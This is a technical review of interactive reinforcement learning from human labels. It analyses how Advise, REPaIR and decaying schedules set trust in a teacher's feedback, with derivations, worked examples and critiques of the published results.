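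All the agents used Bayesian Q-learning, which stores a probability distribution for each Q-value instead of a single number. The agent can estimate the probability that an action is best by drawing many samples from these distributions and counting how often that action has the highest value. Policy shaping uses these probabilities as π_R.

The simulated teacher knew the correct action in every state. It labelled each action with probability L and had consistency C. Griffith and colleagues ran each method 500 times for 300 episodes in four conditions:

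| Method | Game | Ideal (L = 1, C = 1) | Reduced consistency (L = 1, C = 0.55) | Reduced frequency (L = 0.1, C = 1) | Moderate (L = 0.5, C = 0.8) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action biasing | Pac-Man | 0.58 | −0.33 | 0.16 | 0.25 |
| | Frogger | 0.16 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.09 |
| Control sharing | Pac-Man | 0.34 | −2.87 | 0.01 | −0.18 |
| | Frogger | 0.07 | −0.32 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Reward shaping | Pac-Man | 0.54 | −0.47 | 0.14 | 0.17 |
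| | Frogger | 0.11 | 0.00 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| Advise (policy shaping) | Pac-Man | 0.77 | −0.01 | 0.21 | 0.13 |
| | Frogger | 0.45 | 0.02 | 0.16 | 0.22 |

A score of 0 means that the agent collected as much reward as it would have without a teacher. The scale appears to run to 1 for the maximum possible reward, since a score as low as −2.87 would be hard to explain otherwise. (The published table prints the L and C values for reduced consistency and reduced frequency the wrong way round, judging by the paper's text and learning curves.)

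Advise had the highest score in six of the eight comparisons. In Pac-Man with moderate feedback, action biasing and reward shaping scored higher. In Frogger with reduced consistency, action biasing scored slightly higher, but the difference was smaller than the reported standard deviations. The methods differed most clearly in Pac-Man when 45% of the labels were wrong, where Advise matched an agent without a teacher and the three other methods scored lower.

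Control sharing scored −2.87, meaning that the agent lost almost three times as much reward as the best possible teaching could have added. Griffith and colleagues attribute its poor results to the feedback's influence, B, being too high for the amount of information the feedback contained. This could happen with their settings because each label, right or wrong, raised B for that action by 1, while every other time step lowered it by 0.001. After ten labels on the same action, B would need about 9,000 steps without further feedback to drop below 1, and until then the agent would always follow the labels.

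This was one of the two best methods in Knox and Stone's experiments. The difference from Griffith and colleagues' results probably comes from the feedback and how its influence changed over time. Knox and Stone's agents followed a model that averaged a competent person's feedback over similar states, and the model's influence shrank after every episode. Griffith and colleagues' agents kept a separate record for each state and action. These records were full of random errors, and their influence grew with every label.

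Some features of the comparison favoured Advise. It received the true value of C, except in a separate test that gave it wrong values. The researchers tuned the other methods for perfect feedback and kept those settings in the other conditions, where different settings would have helped. With action biasing in Pac-Man, for example, setting r_h to 1,000 improved learning with moderate feedback but severely harmed it at C = 0.55, where the best r_h was 0, which ignores the teacher.

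The teacher also matched the assumptions behind Advise. Its errors were random, and each state had a single correct action because the researchers subtracted 10 points from the reward for all but one of any equally good actions. The people in Cederborg and colleagues' later study approved of several good strategies, so their labels would have fit the assumption of a single correct action less well.

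In Frogger, reward shaping could trap the agent in an infinite loop if r_h was above 1 and feedback was infrequent or inconsistent. The researchers therefore had to use an r_h of 1, in a game where winning was worth 500. Reward shaping's score of 0.00 with unreliable labels may therefore show only that the feedback was too weak to matter. In Pac-Man they could use an r_h of 100, because the agent moved back and forth between neighbouring cells only until the ghost approached and drove it away.

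### A larger Frogger board

Griffith and colleagues then enlarged Frogger to a 6-by-6 grid with four cars, without changing any of the methods' settings. To build the new teacher, they ran Bayesian Q-learning 500 times for 50,000 episodes and took the action with the highest value in each of the 33,360 states it encountered. The teacher again labelled half the actions and was right 80% of the time. Over 160 runs of 50,000 episodes, Advise still learned faster than the agent without a teacher. Action biasing, control sharing and reward shaping had almost no effect.

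This happens because B falls by 0.001 per step, so a single label loses its influence after 1,000 steps. In that time an agent can visit at most 3% of the 33,360 states, so most labels will have lost their influence before the agent returns to the states where they apply. To restore the benefit, a designer would have to retune how fast B rises and falls for every task of a different size.

Advise keeps its label counts no matter how long the agent stays away from a state, and its one setting, Ĉ, does not depend on the size of the board. This makes Advise easier to move from one task to another, at least with a simulated teacher whose error rate is the same everywhere.

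## A fixed trust value and the cost of setting it wrong

Advise has one setting, the estimated consistency Ĉ, which the designer chooses before training. Ĉ determines how far each label moves the agent's beliefs.

### From labels to probabilities

Suppose a teacher has labeled an action "right" u times and "wrong" v times. Griffith and colleagues assume that the teacher knows the correct answer and that noise flips each label independently with probability 1 − C. If the action is the best one, the "right" labels are correct and the "wrong" labels are mistakes, so the probability of this record is proportional to $C^u(1-C)^v$. If the action is not the best one, the "wrong" labels are correct, and the probability is proportional to $C^v(1-C)^u$.

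Bayes' rule compares these two explanations. If both were equally likely before any labels arrived, the probability that the action is best is

$$P = \frac{C^u(1-C)^v}{C^u(1-C)^v + C^v(1-C)^u} = \frac{C^{\Delta}}{C^{\Delta} + (1-C)^{\Delta}}, \qquad \Delta = u - v$$

Dividing P by 1 − P gives the odds, and taking the logarithm gives

$$\ln\frac{P}{1-P} = \Delta\,\ln\frac{C}{1-C}$$

Each net "right" label therefore adds ln(C/(1 − C)) to the log-odds, and each net "wrong" label subtracts the same amount. The agent does not know C, so it uses Ĉ:

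| Ĉ | A "right" label multiplies the odds by | It adds to the log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.25 | −1.39 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.55 | 1.22 | 0.20 |
| 0.6 | 1.5 | 0.41 |
| 0.8 | 4 | 1.39 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 2.20 |
| 0.99 | 99 | 4.60 |

If a teacher whose true C is 0.6 gives an action three net "right" labels, the odds that the action is right are 1.5³, or about 3.4 to 1, a probability of 0.77. An agent that assumes Ĉ = 0.9 calculates odds of 9³, or 729 to 1, a probability of 0.999, even though such actions are wrong 23% of the time. These figures come from applying the formula, and Griffith and colleagues do not report them.

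Only the difference between the two counts matters, so three "right" labels and no "wrong" ones have the same effect as 53 "right" and 50 "wrong". Treating them the same is correct if Ĉ is correct. But a teacher with C = 0.9 would almost never produce a record of 53 to 50, so the record is strong evidence that Ĉ = 0.9 is too high. An agent with fixed trust cannot use that evidence, and again calculates a probability of 0.999.

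So far the formula treats each action separately. Griffith and colleagues also assume that the teacher has one best action in mind for each state, which gives

$$\pi_F(s,a) \propto C^{\Delta_{s,a}}\,(1-C)^{\sum_{j\neq a}\Delta_{s,j}}$$

The ratio between the probabilities of any two actions a and b is C/(1 − C) raised to the power Δ(s, a) − Δ(s, b), so each label still shifts the log-odds by the same amount. But with five actions, each starts at a probability of 0.2. Three net "right" labels on one action raise its probability to 0.46 at C = 0.6 and to 0.995 at Ĉ = 0.9.

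Assuming a single best action lets the agent learn more from each label, because a "right" for one action counts against all the others. Griffith and colleagues defended this assumption in their reply to the reviewers at NIPS, the machine-learning conference that published the paper. They argued that if a teacher approves of several actions, those actions still become more likely than the bad ones, but more slowly.

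Multiplying π_F by the reward-based policy π_R means adding their log-odds:

$$\ln\frac{\pi(s,a)}{\pi(s,b)} = \ln\frac{\pi_R(s,a)}{\pi_R(s,b)} + (\Delta_{s,a}-\Delta_{s,b})\,\ln\frac{\hat C}{1-\hat C}$$

One reviewer objected that multiplication gives the teacher and the rewards equal weight even when one is less reliable. Griffith and colleagues replied that C already accounts for the teacher's reliability. They are right about the formula, but it does so correctly only if Ĉ is close to the true C.

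### Random mistakes and repeated mistakes

Suppose the agent's rewards favour a good action over its only rival by 9 to 1, and the teacher then mistakenly labels the good action "wrong" five times. At Ĉ = 0.8, each label divides the odds by 4, and five of them divide the odds by 1,024. The preference changes from 9 to 1 in favour of the good action to 9 to 1,024 against it, and the agent now chooses it in fewer than one visit in 100. At Ĉ = 0.6 the same five labels would divide the odds by only 7.6, and the agent would still slightly prefer the good action. (These figures are also arithmetic from the formula.)

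If the teacher's errors are random and C really is 0.8, five labels in a row will all be wrong about once in 3,000 sets of five, but this can happen every time if the robot's arm hides the cup whenever the gripper is in that cell.

Random flips cancel out in the long run. A label on a good action is "right" with probability C and "wrong" with probability 1 − C, so on average it changes the log-odds by

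$$(2C-1)\,\ln\frac{\hat C}{1-\hat C}$$

When C and Ĉ are both above 0.5, this is positive. Ĉ affects how fast the evidence builds up and how much it fluctuates, but any value above 0.5 eventually leads to the right action. Noise mainly slows learning. In *Reinforcement Learning from Multi-level and Episodic Human Feedback* (2025), which used simulated ratings on several levels, learning converged more slowly as the share of random ratings grew.

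"Eventually" can mean after many labels, though. With C = 0.6, the majority of the labels on an action is right 60% of the time after one label, 85% after 25 and 98% after 101. The cup task has 80 combinations of cell and action, and the robot took at most 640 actions in its 40 episodes, an average of at most eight per combination. With so few labels, random errors have not yet cancelled out, and the size of Ĉ still matters a great deal.

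Mistakes don't cancel out when the teacher repeats them in the same cell. In a cell where the teacher is always wrong, C is effectively 0, and at Ĉ = 0.8 each label adds 1.39 to the log-odds of the wrong choice. After ten labels, the agent puts the odds against the good action at about a million to one. Setting Ĉ to the teacher's true average does not prevent this. With the teacher who mislabels every move in four of the sixteen cells, an agent that uses the average of 0.75 trusts the labels too little in twelve cells and far too much in four.

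A similar problem occurs when an agent infers the reward from people's choices. Methods often assume *Boltzmann rationality*, which means that people choose better options more often, with a single number setting how reliably they do so. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) tested whether fitting that number to the person could compensate for systematic biases. Fitting it helped with some biases, but for people who were too optimistic, the fitted number did about as well as a default one.

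Mistaken trust can also keep an agent from getting the experience that would correct it. Bonetta, Merler and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Agent Guidance via Entropy*, describe this risk for an agent that asks a vision-language model for help when it is uncertain. If the agent learns to copy a plausible but wrong suggestion, it becomes more certain and asks for help less often in similar states. An Advise agent doesn't choose when to ask, but it also loses the chance to correct a mistake if it stops trying the good action.

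One of the NIPS reviewers worried about a different systematic pattern, which comes from good teaching. To train a rat to pull a chain, a trainer first rewards it for approaching the chain, then only for touching it, and finally only for pulling it. Griffith and colleagues replied that the labels in this case guide exploration, and that what the agent has learned from rewards should take over once the feedback stops. This is plausible if the rewards are informative enough to outweigh the early "right" labels, which Advise keeps at full weight even after the feedback stops.

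### Ignoring a teacher and inverting one

In Advise, the agent ignores the teacher when Ĉ is 0.5, not 0, because ln(0.5/0.5) is 0 and labels have no effect. Below 0.5 the logarithm is negative, so a "right" label counts against the action. At Ĉ = 0.2, each label has the same influence as at Ĉ = 0.8, but in the opposite direction. As Ĉ approaches 0, the agent treats the opposite of every label as increasingly certain.

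A designer who sets Ĉ close to 0 out of caution will do a great deal of harm if the teacher is usually right. With C = 0.8 and Ĉ = 0.2, each label lowers the log-odds of a good action by 0.83 on average, so more feedback makes the agent more certain of the wrong answer. The same happens with C = 0.2 and Ĉ = 0.8. When the teacher's errors are random flips, feedback leads the agent to the right action only if C and Ĉ are on the same side of 0.5.

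*Reinforcement Learning with Feedback from Multiple Humans with Diverse Skills* (Yamagata, McConville and Santos-Rodríguez, 2021) confirmed the symmetry in a simulation. When the agent estimated C during training, teachers with C = 0.2 and C = 0.8 led to very similar results. Teachers with C closest to 0.5 helped least.

A teacher's errors can therefore matter less than a wrong assumption about them. *Human irrationality* (2021) found the same when an agent infers rewards from behaviour. Assuming by default that people were Boltzmann-rational, when they were not, did much more damage than the irrational behaviour itself. In one example, a short-sighted person walks to a nearby reward because a better one is too far away to notice. If the agent assumes the person has seen both, it infers that the nearby reward is almost as good as the distant one, or better.

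### Experiments with the wrong value

Griffith and colleagues tested how a wrong Ĉ affects Advise in their small versions of Pac-Man and Frogger. The simulated teacher had a true C of 0.8 and labelled half of the actions, while the agent assumed a Ĉ of 1.0, 0.8 or 0.55. They ran each setting 500 times, with 300 episodes per run.

At Ĉ = 0.55, the agent learned about as fast as one without a teacher. Each label then adds 0.20 to the log-odds instead of 1.39, so the agent needs seven labels to learn what it should from one. Trusting a teacher too little wastes good feedback, but the agent has little to lose compared with learning alone as long as Ĉ stays above 0.5. The Ĉ of 0.7 that Cederborg and colleagues used for all their volunteers was also fairly cautious, since it multiplies the odds by 2.3 per label. For a teacher who is wrong 8.5% of the time, like the average volunteer in Loftin and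 colleagues' dog-training study, the correct factor would be nearly 11.

Ĉ = 1.0 worked better than the true value in both games, even though the formula makes the best use of the labels when Ĉ is correct. Griffith and colleagues don't give a reason, but a plausible one is that the agent wastes less time exploring. As Ĉ approaches 1, the agent chooses the action with the best label count and uses rewards to break ties. In a small game with frequent labels that are right 80% of the time, that count soon favours the right action almost everywhere.

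They warned that overestimating C can still lead to a worse final policy, especially when feedback is very infrequent. Suppose there are two actions and the teacher mistakenly labels the good one "wrong". If the agent's estimate Ĉ is close to 1, it switches to the bad action at once. The teacher's next label will probably call the bad action "wrong" too, making the two actions' label counts equal again. That label arrives after about two visits to the state if the teacher labels half of the actions, but after about 100 visits if the teacher labels one in 100. Until then, the agent keeps choosing the bad action unless its rewards provide overwhelming evidence against the first label.

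Griffith and colleagues still recommended using the closest overestimate of C, as one of the NIPS reviewers had suggested in almost the same words. Their experiment gives this advice little support, because they tested only one overestimate, with a teacher who made random errors, was right 80% of the time and gave plenty of feedback. The same reviewer asked for tests with labels on fewer than 1% of actions, but the lowest rate in the published experiments was 10%. Overestimating C is also much riskier when C may be below 0.5, because an agent with Ĉ above 0.5 would then trust feedback that is wrong more often than right.

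Methods without a Ĉ still require the same choice in a less convenient form, such as the value of r_h in action biasing. With moderate feedback (L = 0.5, C = 0.8), Griffith and colleagues got good results in both games with an r_h of 100, 500 or 1,000. The exact value mattered far less there than in Pac-Man at C = 0.55, where a large r_h severely harmed performance.

The formula for Advise suggests why the best r_h depends on C. If an agent chooses each action with a probability proportional to $e^{Q/\tau}$, multiplying by π_F has the same effect as adding a bonus to the Q-value for every net label:

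$$\text{bonus per label} = \tau\,\ln\frac{\hat C}{1-\hat C}$$

By this measure, a label from a teacher with C = 0.8 should get about seven times the bonus of one from a teacher with C = 0.55. The bonus is in points, so it also depends on the scale of the rewards and on how much the agent explores. When Knox and Stone let people teach during reinforcement learning, they set the maximum weight for action biasing to 100 on Mountain Car and 200 on cart pole. They chose these values from earlier tests of what worked, which a designer with a new task doesn't have.

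Yamagata and colleagues kept Ĉ at 0.8 and varied the teacher, again in a 5-by-5 Pac-Man game. Their simulated teachers used a policy that had learned to win every game, and commented on 20% of the agent's actions. The agent used ordinary Q-learning, and the results are averages over 200 runs of 2,000 episodes. They report that a wrong Ĉ severely affected performance when the agent had one teacher at a time.

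The experiments used τ = 1.5, so at Ĉ = 0.8 one net label adds a bonus of only about 2 points, in a game where winning earns 500. But labels add up over 2,000 episodes. Suppose the teacher's true C is 0.2 and the agent keeps making the same bad first move. It receives about 400 labels on that move, 320 of them "right" and 80 "wrong". The net count of 240 adds a bonus of about 500 points, as much as winning the game. The difference between two Q-values is bounded but the net count is not, so with this way of exploring, labels weighted by a fixed Ĉ on the wrong side of 0.5 would eventually outweigh any reward.

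In a second test, eight teachers gave feedback at once, with true values of C spread evenly between 0.2 and 0.9. If those values were 0.2, 0.3 and so on, about 55% of all the labels were correct. An agent that assumes 0.8 for everyone trusts three teachers who are wrong more often than right, gives weight to one who is guessing, and trusts the best one too little. An agent that estimated a separate C for each teacher learned clearly faster than both the agent that assumed 0.8 and an agent without teachers.

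Trust can also be set as a fixed probability of following advice. *Improving interactive reinforcement learning* (2019) studied agents that another trained agent advised on which action to take. When much of the advice was wrong, agents that followed it only 25% of the time did much better than those that followed it more often, because they could choose for themselves the rest of the time. The quality of the advice also affected the reward far more than its frequency. But following advice only 25% of the time also means ignoring three quarters of the good advice.

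### Trust that shrinks on a schedule

Many designers choose a starting weight for the teacher's feedback and a rate at which that weight shrinks during training. At any given point, this form of fixed trust reduces the weight of good and bad feedback by the same factor.

Suppose an Advise agent also used Knox and Stone's schedule, which reduced the weight on feedback by 2% after every episode. In the earlier example, five mistaken labels turned a 9 to 1 preference for the good action into 9 to 1,024. If no more labels arrive and the reward-based preference stays at 9 to 1, the agent favours the good action again after about 57 episodes. By then, five correct labels in another cell have also lost two thirds of their weight.

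Recovery takes much longer if the teacher repeats the mistake, adding one wrong label in every episode. The number of labels grows while the weight of each one shrinks. Their total effect peaks after about 50 episodes, when it equals that of 18 labels at full weight, and the agent does not prefer the good action again until about episode 250. The schedule guarantees that the rewards eventually outweigh the labels, which a constant Ĉ does not, but here that takes more than six times as long as the whole robot experiment.

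A schedule also assumes that the teacher is most useful at the start, which is often reasonable because the agent knows least then. But if a teacher starts by guessing and improves later, the schedule gives the guesses more weight than the correct labels.

With a competent teacher, schedules can work well. *A Comparative Evaluation of Teacher-Guided Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Autonomous Cyber Operations* (2025) trained agents for a network-security task, at first purely by imitating a teacher's recommendations. One version reduced the teacher's influence by 25% after each training interval, and another removed it after three intervals. Both reached the teacher's level by about episode 20, five times as fast as an agent without a teacher. The two schedules did equally well, which suggests that the details matter little when the advice is good and the agent learns it quickly.

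The details mattered more in *Teacher-Guided Policy Optimization for On-Policy Reasoning Distillation under Large Policy Divergence* (2026), which trains a language model to reason using both rewards and guidance from a teacher model. It compared four schedules:

| Starting weight | Change over time | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.002 | None | Competitive at first, then an early plateau |
| 0.02 | Falls to zero by step 200 | Low rewards early in training |
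| 0.002 | Falls to zero at the end of training, about step 300 | Lower final reward than with a cut-off at step 200 |
| 0.002 | Falls to zero at step 200 | Highest final reward |

The best schedule left the model 100 steps to learn from rewards alone. A designer can't tell in advance from the teacher's guidance that step 200 is the right place to stop, so they have to try several schedules, each of which requires a training run.

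A schedule can also remove a good teacher too soon. In *Guiding Reinforcement Learning Using Uncertainty-Aware Large Language Models*, Shoaeinaeini and Harrison (2024) used a language model as the teacher in a grid world where the agent had to fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal. After training on the task, the teacher chose the correct action about 90% of the time. When the teacher's weight fell steadily from 1 to 0 over 3,040 episodes, the agent's rewards tended to decline during training, which suggests the agent had not learned to do the task without the teacher.

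Even so, the total reward over training was 2,978, compared with 938 for an agent without a teacher. A third agent, which gave the teacher less weight when the teacher was uncertain, collected 4,319. That agent could still rely on the teacher in the final episodes, so part of its advantage may come from keeping a teacher who was usually right. All the runs used the same random seed, so the results don't show how much the totals would vary with other seeds.

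## Learning trust from the returns of whole episodes

With fixed trust, the designer has to guess how good the teacher will be. Kessler Faulkner and colleagues tried to remove this guess with REPaIR (Revision Estimation from Partially Incorrect Resources), an algorithm presented at the robotics conference ICRA in 2020. REPaIR is a filter between the teacher and an ordinary interactive learner. After each episode, the agent uses the return to decide which of the teacher's labels to keep, discard or invert.

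### From a return to a revised label

Kessler Faulkner and colleagues use the return as the reference signal because they assume the reward function is correct. The immediate reward would be a poor guide in a sparse-reward task. They also wanted to use less memory than Sridharan's earlier method, which had to store several policies learned from rewards.

During an episode, the agent records each state s, each action a and the label it received. At the end it compares the episode's return with the best return it has stored for each of those actions, and keeps the higher of the two. Let R_max(s, a) be the best return of any episode in which the agent took action a in state s. The agent rescales this number to lie between 0 and 1:

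$$x(s,a) = \frac{R_{\max}(s,a) - \min R_{\max}}{\max R_{\max} - \min R_{\max}}$$

The minimum and maximum are taken over all the stored values, so x is 1 for an action from the best episode so far and 0 for the action with the lowest stored value. Trust in a "right" label is x, and trust in a "wrong" label is 1 − x.

The agent keeps a label if trust is at least t_max, inverts it if trust is at most t_min, and discards it otherwise. A trust of 0 therefore makes the agent invert the teacher's labels, as a Ĉ of 0 does in Advise.

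Storing the best return protects good moves that the agent makes early in an episode. In most early episodes, a sensible first move leads to failure because of something the agent does later. An average would count those failures against the first move, whereas a maximum ignores them once the move has led to a success. The rationale, in the paper's words, is that an action "should not be catastrophic" if it led to one of the higher returns seen. Some of REPaIR's problems arise because this is a much lower standard than being the best action available.

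(The published pseudocode stores a separate best return for each label but looks it up by state and action alone. This makes no difference if an action always gets the same label, but it could matter with a teacher who labels the same action differently on different occasions.)

### Filling two bins

In the simulated task, the agent has sixteen objects and must put four in one bin and two in another. It can add an object to either bin, remove one from either bin, or end the task. The agent receives a reward of 100 for ending the task with the right contents in the bins, −10 for ending it with the wrong contents, and −1 for every other action. If the agent has not ended the task after 100 actions, the episode stops with a reward of −10.

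The best possible episode has six placements and a correct ending, for a return of 94. Giving up immediately returns −10, and never ending the task returns about −110.

Suppose the agent has seen all three, and a mistaken teacher says "right" when it ends the task with both bins empty. No episode that finishes this way can return more than −10, so trust in the label is (−10 + 110)/(94 + 110), or about 0.49. What happens next depends on the method that receives the revised labels. Kessler Faulkner and colleagues tested REPaIR with control sharing and action biasing (TAMER-P and TAMER-W in their paper) and with policy shaping, and gave each its own thresholds:

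| Best return | Label | Trust | Control sharing (0.05, 0.85) | Action biasing (0, 0.95) | Policy shaping (0.05, 0.35) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 94 | "right" | 1 | keep | keep | keep |
| 94 | "wrong" | 0 | invert | invert | invert |
| −10 | "right" | 0.49 | discard | discard | keep |
| −10 | "wrong" | 0.51 | discard | discard | keep |
| −110 | "right" | 0 | invert | invert | invert |
| −110 | "wrong" | 1 | keep | keep | keep |

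(These values, and the other worked examples for this task, follow from the published formula and thresholds. The paper does not report them.)

Policy shaping keeps the mistaken label even though ending the task with empty bins always fails. The worst episode's return is so low that giving up at once falls about halfway between the worst result and the best. The scale can also shift, because its lower end is the lowest of the stored *best* returns, which rises once every action from the −110 episode has also occurred in a better one. If it rose to −20, trust in the same "right" label would fall to 0.09 and policy shaping would discard it, although the agent would have learned nothing new about giving up early.

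An action from the best episode ends up as "right" and an action with the worst record ends up as "wrong", whichever label the teacher gave it. With the control-sharing thresholds, the teacher's label changes the result only when x is roughly between 0.05 and 0.15 or between 0.85 and 0.95. For other values of x, the agent either discards the label or replaces it with one based only on returns. Policy shaping relies on the teacher much more, since the label matters whenever x is between 0.05 and 0.95.

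### What the 83%, 83% and 100% count

The simulated teacher gave correct labels in a randomly chosen 0, 20, 40, 60, 80 or 100% of the states and incorrect labels in the rest. Its errors therefore depended on the state, which is the kind of error REPaIR is meant to handle. Kessler Faulkner and colleagues ran each method for 100 episodes, repeated this 30 times for each type of teacher, and measured the total reward over each run of 100 episodes.

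With REPaIR, the underlying method's trust setting was always 0.8. Without it, they tried ten settings for each method, running from 0.1 to 1 for control sharing and action biasing and from 0.01 to 0.99 for policy shaping. The table shows how many of the ten settings REPaIR beat, how many it did not differ from significantly, and how many it lost to:

| States with correct labels | Control sharing | Action biasing | Policy shaping |
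|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 7 / 1 / 2 | 7 / 1 / 2 | 5 / 1 / 4 |
| 20% | 7 / 1 / 2 | 7 / 2 / 1 | 6 / 4 / 0 |
| 40% | 8 / 2 / 0 | 10 / 0 / 0 | 10 / 0 / 0 |
| 60% | 0 / 6 / 4 | 3 / 3 / 4 | 5 / 2 / 3 |
| 80% | 0 / 6 / 4 | 3 / 4 / 3 | 5 / 3 / 2 |
| 100% | 3 / 2 / 5 | 1 / 3 / 6 | 6 / 1 / 3 |

The paper's main result is that REPaIR "matched or exceeded" performance in 83.33% of cases for control sharing, 83.33% for action biasing and 100% for policy shaping. Each case is one row of the table, so 83.33% means five rows out of six. A row counts if REPaIR beat or tied with more than half of the ten settings. The row for control sharing with 80% correct states counts because REPaIR tied with six settings, although it lost to the other four and beat none.

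REPaIR won 93 of the table's 180 comparisons, tied 42 and lost 45. Most of the wins came with bad teachers. It won 67 comparisons and lost 11 in the top three rows, but won 26 and lost 34 in the bottom three, where most states had correct labels. With a perfect teacher, it lost to half of the settings for control sharing, 60% for action biasing and 30% for policy shaping. Kessler Faulkner and colleagues acknowledge that REPaIR can reduce performance when feedback is perfect, and that the best results came from matching fixed trust to the teacher's quality.

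They conclude that REPaIR matches or improves *expected* performance when the teacher's quality is unknown. Counting wins does not quite establish this, because a few large losses can outweigh many small gains. The conclusion also treats all ten settings as equally likely choices, although for policy shaping five of them are below 0.5 and so reverse the teacher's labels. The published counts do not identify which settings REPaIR beat, but it seems likely that it beat all five of these whenever most labels were correct. If so, in the bottom three rows it won only one of the 15 comparisons with settings above 0.5, tied six and lost eight. A designer who assumes only that the teacher is right more often than not would then have gained little from REPaIR in these simulations.

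The ten settings also don't include ignoring the teacher, which is the same as plain Q-learning. The paper reports that REPaIR outperformed Q-learning at 80 and 100% correct states with control sharing, and at 60, 80 and 100% with the other two methods. So at 40%, REPaIR could beat every fixed setting for action biasing and policy shaping by limiting the damage from wrong feedback, without showing an advantage over an agent with no teacher. The result at 0% is more disappointing, because inverting every label would have given the agent perfect feedback.

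Two of the baselines, control sharing and action biasing, were also weaker than they might have been. Kessler Faulkner and colleagues reduced the influence of feedback in both by 0.01% per episode, whereas Knox and Stone had used 2%. Over 100 episodes this is a reduction of only about 1%, so the simulations compared REPaIR with almost constant trust and provide little evidence about schedules that shrink faster. In action biasing, the highest weight was 1, so a label could change an action's score by at most one point, the same as the penalty for a single step.

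### Five runs on a robot

The robot test used the cup task, with an object detector as the teacher. Kessler Faulkner and colleagues compared policy shaping with a fixed Ĉ of 0.2, with a fixed Ĉ of 0.8, and with REPaIR. They ran each version five times for 40 episodes.

| Version | Average total reward over 40 episodes |
|---|---|
| Fixed Ĉ of 0.2 | 1026.7 |
| Fixed Ĉ of 0.8 | 1680.2 |
| REPaIR | 1788.3 |

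The differences were not statistically significant (p = 0.44). REPaIR's lead over a Ĉ of 0.8 was 108 points, about what one extra successful grasp in 40 episodes would add. The comparison did not include a robot without a teacher, so we also cannot tell whether the detector's labels helped. Kessler Faulkner and colleagues present the test as a proof of concept, and it shows that a physical robot can learn with labels filtered this way.

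The thresholds were now 0 and 0.95. Suppose the arm hides the cup and the detector labels a good move "wrong". If the agent has made that move in its best episode so far, trust is 0 and the agent inverts the label. If it has made the move only in a slightly longer successful episode, trust is just above 0 and the agent discards the label. Both outcomes are better than using a fixed Ĉ of 0.8, where the same mistake counts against the move every time. But the agent must first have made at least one successful grasp by a route through that cell.

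### One return for every step

A return measures a whole episode, but REPaIR uses it to judge each label in that episode separately. This is a version of the *credit assignment problem*, the problem of working out which of many actions caused a result.

Suppose the agent has put four objects in the first bin. It adds a fifth by mistake, takes it out again, and completes the task. The return is 92, so x is at least 0.99 for every action in the episode, including the mistake. A careful teacher will have labelled the mistake "wrong". Trust in this correct label is at most 0.01, so the agent inverts it to "right" if it uses the thresholds for control sharing or policy shaping. If it uses the thresholds for action biasing, it discards the label.

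A wasted move lowers the return so little, on a scale of 204 points, that REPaIR barely distinguishes a detour from a direct route. With the first two sets of thresholds, the agent inverts a "wrong" label on any action that has appeared in a successful episode with up to 16 moves before the ending, although six are enough to succeed. As the agent succeeds more often, it turns more of the teacher's correct "wrong" labels into "right" ones, and the labels no longer show which move is better.

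This may partly explain the losses with a perfect teacher, especially for control sharing, where the agent acts on labels directly. Kessler Faulkner and colleagues give the simpler explanation that an agent with very high fixed trust can take full advantage of correct feedback, and both explanations could be true.

Q-values offer a finer comparison but take time to become accurate. An agent can also estimate what each step contributed by comparing many episodes. *Reinforcement Learning from Multi-level and Episodic Human Feedback* takes this approach when the only feedback is a person's score at the end of each episode. Its agent fits a reward function to the scores instead of giving every step the same credit. If a wasted move appears in both good and bad episodes, such a model can in principle learn that the move did not cause the success.

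### Before the first success

Until the agent succeeds, its best return so far comes from its least bad failure. Suppose it gives up immediately in its first episode, for a return of −10. In its second, it places an object and then wanders until time runs out, for a return of −110. A perfect teacher has called giving up "wrong" and placing the object "right".

The formula now gives x = 1 for giving up and x = 0 for placing the object, so trust in both of the teacher's labels is 0. With any of the three sets of thresholds, the agent would invert both. If it later places an object and then gives up, the return of −11 raises trust in the "right" label to 0.99. The agent then accepts the correct label, but only because a short failure has a higher return than a long one.

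How much harm this does depends on the method. In policy shaping with the simulation settings, one label has the same effect as about 0.7 points of Q-value, so the penalty of 10 for giving up far outweighs the label. A control-sharing agent with a trust setting of 0.8 follows the labels about four times out of five, regardless of its Q-values.

The first success may also take a long time. An agent choosing among the five actions at random would complete the bin task by the shortest route about once in 5,200 episodes, and the simulations lasted 100 episodes. Q-learning finds the goal much sooner because it quickly learns not to end the task in states where that has already failed. But the labels would be most useful before the first success, when REPaIR has almost nothing to judge them by.

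Sparse rewards cause the same difficulty when researchers use returns to simulate a teacher. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) notes that the return over a stretch of behaviour is uninformative in many sparse-reward environments, such as Atari games. It also tests a rating based on how far the rewards in each stretch fell short of an expert model's prediction. This rating gives a signal even when the agent scores no points, but an agent that is still learning the task has no expert model to use.

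### Lucky episodes

The bin task is deterministic, which means the same action in the same state always has the same result. If an action once led to a return of 94, the agent can get 94 that way again.

In a random environment, a single high return may be luck. For example, a gamble might return 94 one time in 20 and −110 otherwise, an average of about −100, while a safe action always returns 80. After 50 attempts, there is a 92% chance that the gamble has returned 94 at least once. Its x is then 1, compared with 0.93 for the safe action. If the teacher correctly calls the gamble "wrong", the agent inverts the label from then on, however often the gamble fails, because a stored maximum never goes down.

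An average or a high percentile of the returns would be less sensitive to luck than the maximum, but it would count later mistakes against good early moves, which the maximum avoids. The simulations cannot show which error does more harm, because the results of actions in them were not random. The robot test had some physical noise, but five runs are too few to measure its effect.

### Thresholds and separate records

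A designer using REPaIR must still choose the underlying method's trust setting, and must also choose two thresholds. Kessler Faulkner and colleagues argue that the thresholds depend on the task and the learning method but not on the teacher's quality, so a designer could set them once and use them with any teacher. In the simulations, they used the same pair for all six levels of teacher quality. But they do not explain how they chose the values, and for policy shaping the upper threshold rose from 0.35 in the bin task to 0.95 on the robot. Using 0.95 in the bin task would by itself switch the label on giving up early from "keep" to "discard".

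A designer who can test thresholds on a task beforehand could also test fixed trust values, although the best fixed value would change with the teacher. It is hard to judge from two small tasks whether thresholds carry over better between teachers than fixed values do.

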